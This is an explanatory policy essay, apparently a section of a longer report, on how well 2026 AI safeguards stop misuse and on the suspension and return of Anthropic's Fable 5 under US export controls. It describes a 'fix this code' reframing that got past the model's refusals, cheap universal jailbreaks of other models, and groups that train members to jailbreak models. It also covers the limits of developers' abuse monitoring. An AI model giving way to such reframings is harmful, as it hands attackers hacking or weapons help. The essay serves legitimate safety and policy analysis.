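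Neither case tests the safeguards that Anthropic later relied on to release Fable 5. Anthropic notes that even Claude Opus 4.6, which came out several months after the espionage campaign, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. The 2025 attackers mainly had to get past the model's refusals and avoid attention. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's blocking classifiers made simple offensive tasks much harder, so the same group might have failed or needed far more time. But Fable 5 is also much more capable, so a group that got past the classifiers could do more.

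Violent groups have started to share jailbreaks as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak AI models so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, but do not say how often either group succeeded or how much more the models helped than a search engine would have. Training still matters because it lets people who are not good at jailbreaking use methods that others have found. AISI's estimate that a novice would need much longer than an expert applies only to a novice working alone.

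### The misuse that nobody reports

Reported cases are a poor sample of misuse because developers can disclose only the attacks they detect. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. That count doesn't show what share of such networks it caught, which would be about 91% if four similar networks escaped its notice and about 9% if 400 did.

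An attacker may have got most of the help before being caught, as the thefts from 17 organisations show. So unless the developer catches attackers early, the share of attackers detected is higher than the share of harm prevented. The safeguards also stop people who give up after a refusal, or who never try because they expect to be caught, but reports leave these people out.

Developers have reasons to be selective in disclosing the misuse they find. Describing an attack they disrupted shows that their monitoring works, while admitting that a jailbreak helped someone cause serious harm could lead to lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality from participants in their bug bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, and that each company grades the severity of the participants' findings. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak,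 with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Claims that safeguards have failed also need checking. After a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. The review is some evidence that such misuse was uncommon, but it could have missed skilled attackers, who try to pass as honest programmers.

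A developer could get a better estimate by hiring people to attempt realistic attacks on the service that customers use, from ordinary accounts and without telling the staff who monitor abuse. It could then count how many attacks the staff catch and measure how much help each tester gets before being caught. Because the developer would know how many attacks were attempted, it could calculate the share caught, which it can't do from reports of real abuse. The estimate would still depend on how closely the testers resemble real attackers.

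### Estimates for different attackers

The evidence supports only rough ranges, which are judgements rather than measurements. They apply to the best-protected models of 2026, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and to the subjects their strongest safeguards cover. The share of misuse stopped includes only cases where the safeguards prevent the model from helping, not attacks that fail for other reasons.

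| Attacker | Plausible share of misuse stopped |
|---|---|
| Casual user who asks directly or copies a known jailbreak | 90–99% |
| Skilled criminal or small group that can develop jailbreaks and replace banned accounts | 25–90% |
| State-backed group with experts, money and months to spend | 0–50% |

The estimate for casual users has the best support. Fable 5 resisted the 30 public techniques that Anthropic's partner tried, and all of FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed against both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of misuse stopped could fall sharply for a few days after someone publishes a new universal jailbreak. It would be much lower on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for anyone willing to experiment, since finding a universal jailbreak for those models cost less than $300 on average.

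The range for skilled attackers is wide because the best tests have conflicting results. AISI's experts needed hours to break safeguards, but had information that criminals lack. Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but a criminal who found one would have no reason to report it. Monitoring also catches some of these attackers. OpenAI's system recognised about four fifths of the dangerous cyber cases in a hard set of examples. That figure comes closer than most to measuring s, but it counts conversations, not attackers or harm.

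For states, the upper limit of 50% may be too high. The group that attacked 30 organisations in 2025 got past Claude's refusals and did much of its work before Anthropic stopped it. Better classifiers would have slowed it down, but a government can assign a team to spend months getting past them or try to steal the model's weights. States also have their own capable hackers, so some of the misuse that gets through adds little to what they could already do.

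The overall share of misuse that the safeguards stop depends on which attackers would do most of the harm. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of misuse by casual users, 60% by skilled groups and 25% by states.

| Source of the potential harm | Overall share stopped | The safeguard lowers total harm if the chance of release without it, relative to the chance with it, is above |
|---|---|---|
| 70% casual users, 20% skilled groups, 10% states | 81% | 19% |
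| 10% casual users, 60% skilled groups, 30% states | 53% | 47% |

The first row could describe biological weapons, where the main fear is that a model will give untrained people abilities they lacked. The second is closer to serious cybercrime and espionage. If a developer would have been a third as likely to release the model without safeguards, the same safeguards reduce expected harm in the first case and increase it in the second, before counting any benefit to defenders.

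## Whether a release can be stopped or reversed when safeguards fail

A developer that can switch off a model after its safeguards fail can limit the damage. In the running example, releasing the model with a safeguard that stops 70% of misuse adds 15 units of harm a year. If a universal jailbreak removes all protection, the rate rises to 50. If the developer withdraws the model within a week of the jailbreak, the model adds about one unit of harm in that time. If nobody notices the jailbreak for six months, the model adds 25.

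The main test of whether a release can be stopped or reversed is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended three days after its June 2026 launch because of a US export-control order. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the US had used export controls of this kind to restrict an AI model.

### From launch to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

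Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. According to Fortune (2026), the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

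The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, and the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5 also lost access.

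### "Fix this code"

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She describes the bypass in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using both open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn those repairs into scripts for testing them.

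Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for weak points. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when the company repeated the work with them. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only let through requests that were probably harmless, which the safeguards block as a safety margin.

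Moussouris argued that this behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the models, not of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic blocked the technique within weeks, but the fix made the model worse for defenders, much as Moussouris had predicted.

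### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its order or its reasons at the time, Just Security noted, though Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. Officials and advisers gave several explanations:

- David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the post).
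- Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could as well, according to CyberScoop.
- The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, a source told Semafor. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported.

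Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to Anthropic disputed that the company had refused to fix anything. It also reports the most serious charge, that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. None of these statements includes an example of a task that the bypassed Fable 5 could do and weaker models could not, whereas Anthropic named the models that had matched Fable 5.

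The government's position is stronger as a judgement about future risk. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a minor bypass of Fable 5 matters more than the same bypass of GPT-5.5, because a better jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose much greater abilities. Amazon's report showed that a gap in the safeguards existed within three days of launch, but it did not show that the gap led to anything dangerous.

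A rule that any bypass justifies withdrawal would have applied to many other models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day in tests by the bug-bounty firm 0DIN. In the same comparison, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

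Officials had also not acted on a more worrying result that was public when Fable 5 went on sale. CNAS notes that Anthropic's own launch documents reported a UK AISI jailbreak that took hours to develop for single exchanges and days to extend to longer tasks.

### Repair and return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The US testing body CAISI and the National Security Agency found the first changes insufficient and asked for more, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

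By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were not weak by industry standards, and the new classifier closed one gap in them.

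Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer could not tell from this case how serious a jailbreak must be to end a release, or how good a repair must be to restore it.

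### How much a recall prevents

The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the letter arrived, even though Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. A company that runs a model on its own servers can therefore quickly end access for everyone, including attackers.

When a company switches off a model, attackers keep whatever they have already obtained from it. Someone who uses the model to run attacks day after day loses most of its help, but someone who has spent a week collecting laboratory instructions can carry on without it. Recall is therefore a better remedy for cybercrime than for biological weapons, unless the company acts before the attacker has collected enough instructions.

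Stopping or reversing a release also depends on somebody reporting the failure. Amazon's researchers told the authorities what they had found. Criminals would not, so if only they know of a jailbreak, the company has to discover it through its own monitoring, and the harm continues until it does.

A company may also hesitate to withdraw a model whose release it would have been willing to delay. A delay means losing future sales, while a shutdown disrupts, without warning, customers who have built the model into their work. Anthropic's experience is only a loose example, because the company thought the bypass was minor and had good evidence for this. It has never had to decide whether to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak it considered dangerous.

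### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
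| Breadth | The technique works on one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example because the flaw can't be repaired soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they end the assessment and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

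*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples in which Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a standard database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0. Asking a model to fix some code is easy and anyone could think of it, but that would not count towards the rating because weaker models gave the same help.

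A jailbreak's rating depends on the date because it is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed publicly in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

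That is reasonable for a flaw that people have had years to repair, but less so for a general ability to hack. Suppose three companies sell models with Mythos-level abilities behind breakable safeguards. A universal jailbreak of one might score low on capability gain because attackers could get similar help by jailbreaking the others. Each jailbreak would look minor, even though attackers could do far more harm than before any of the models came out. To avoid this, assessors could exclude from the baseline any rival model that must also be jailbroken to do the task.

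The scale also doesn't specify who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they point out that developers look better if they grade jailbreaks leniently. CNAS would instead have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it on similar criteria. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a simple repair to identity checks or an end to public access. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model.

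### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot switch off downloaded copies or add a new classifier to them. US export controls do not help much either. Moussouris notes that they cannot reach foreign and open-weight systems, and expects many of these to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

A mistake about safeguards does much more harm when the model is open-weight. In the running example, a hosted model whose safeguards fail completely adds about one unit of harm if the company withdraws it within a week. An open-weight model with the same abilities and no working safeguards adds harm at the same rate until substitutes catch up, for a total of 50 units if that takes a year. Its developer therefore has to find the mistake before publishing the weights.

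Open-weight models also shorten the period in which recalling a hosted model is useful. AISI estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. A recall in the first week after a release therefore denies attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere, but a year later they might be able to get nearly all of those abilities from open-weight models.

### Who can block a release

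Several laws and proposals give governments some influence over releases, but most of those in force in the United States do not include the power to refuse one.

| Measure | What it allows or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government testing before release, if the developer agrees | In force |
| US export controls | A ban on use by foreign nationals | Used once against a model, on a disputed legal basis |
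| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction by developers, and orders to restrict or recall a model | In force |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Proposed |

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 went on sale. It required agencies to design a voluntary testing framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the NSA would run classified benchmarks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval.

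Developers now have reason to treat the testing as compulsory. Kessler told the House committee that companies know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path set out in the order. After the suspension, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. One person familiar with the Fable 5 case described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

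The legal basis for that pressure is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a private letter to tell a company that it needed an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but applied the ban to foreign nationals from every country. For foreigners inside the United States, the department also has to show that the company "released" technology to them, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

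Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing domestic misuse. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, who lost access only because the company could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have kept selling Fable 5 to all Americans, including criminals.

State laws mostly give the public information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements can expose a careless release, but the developer still decides whether to release a model.

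The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. In METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which is based largely on the code, the developer itself assesses the risks and decides whether to accept them. The Act does not require approval before release, but it lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to the EU market, so a model could remain available elsewhere.

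*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three main bills in the US Congress that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

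An approval rule would take the decision away from a company that profits from the release. But a regulator that asked only whether the safeguard stops most misuse would approve the model in the running example without weighing the 15 units of harm its release adds.
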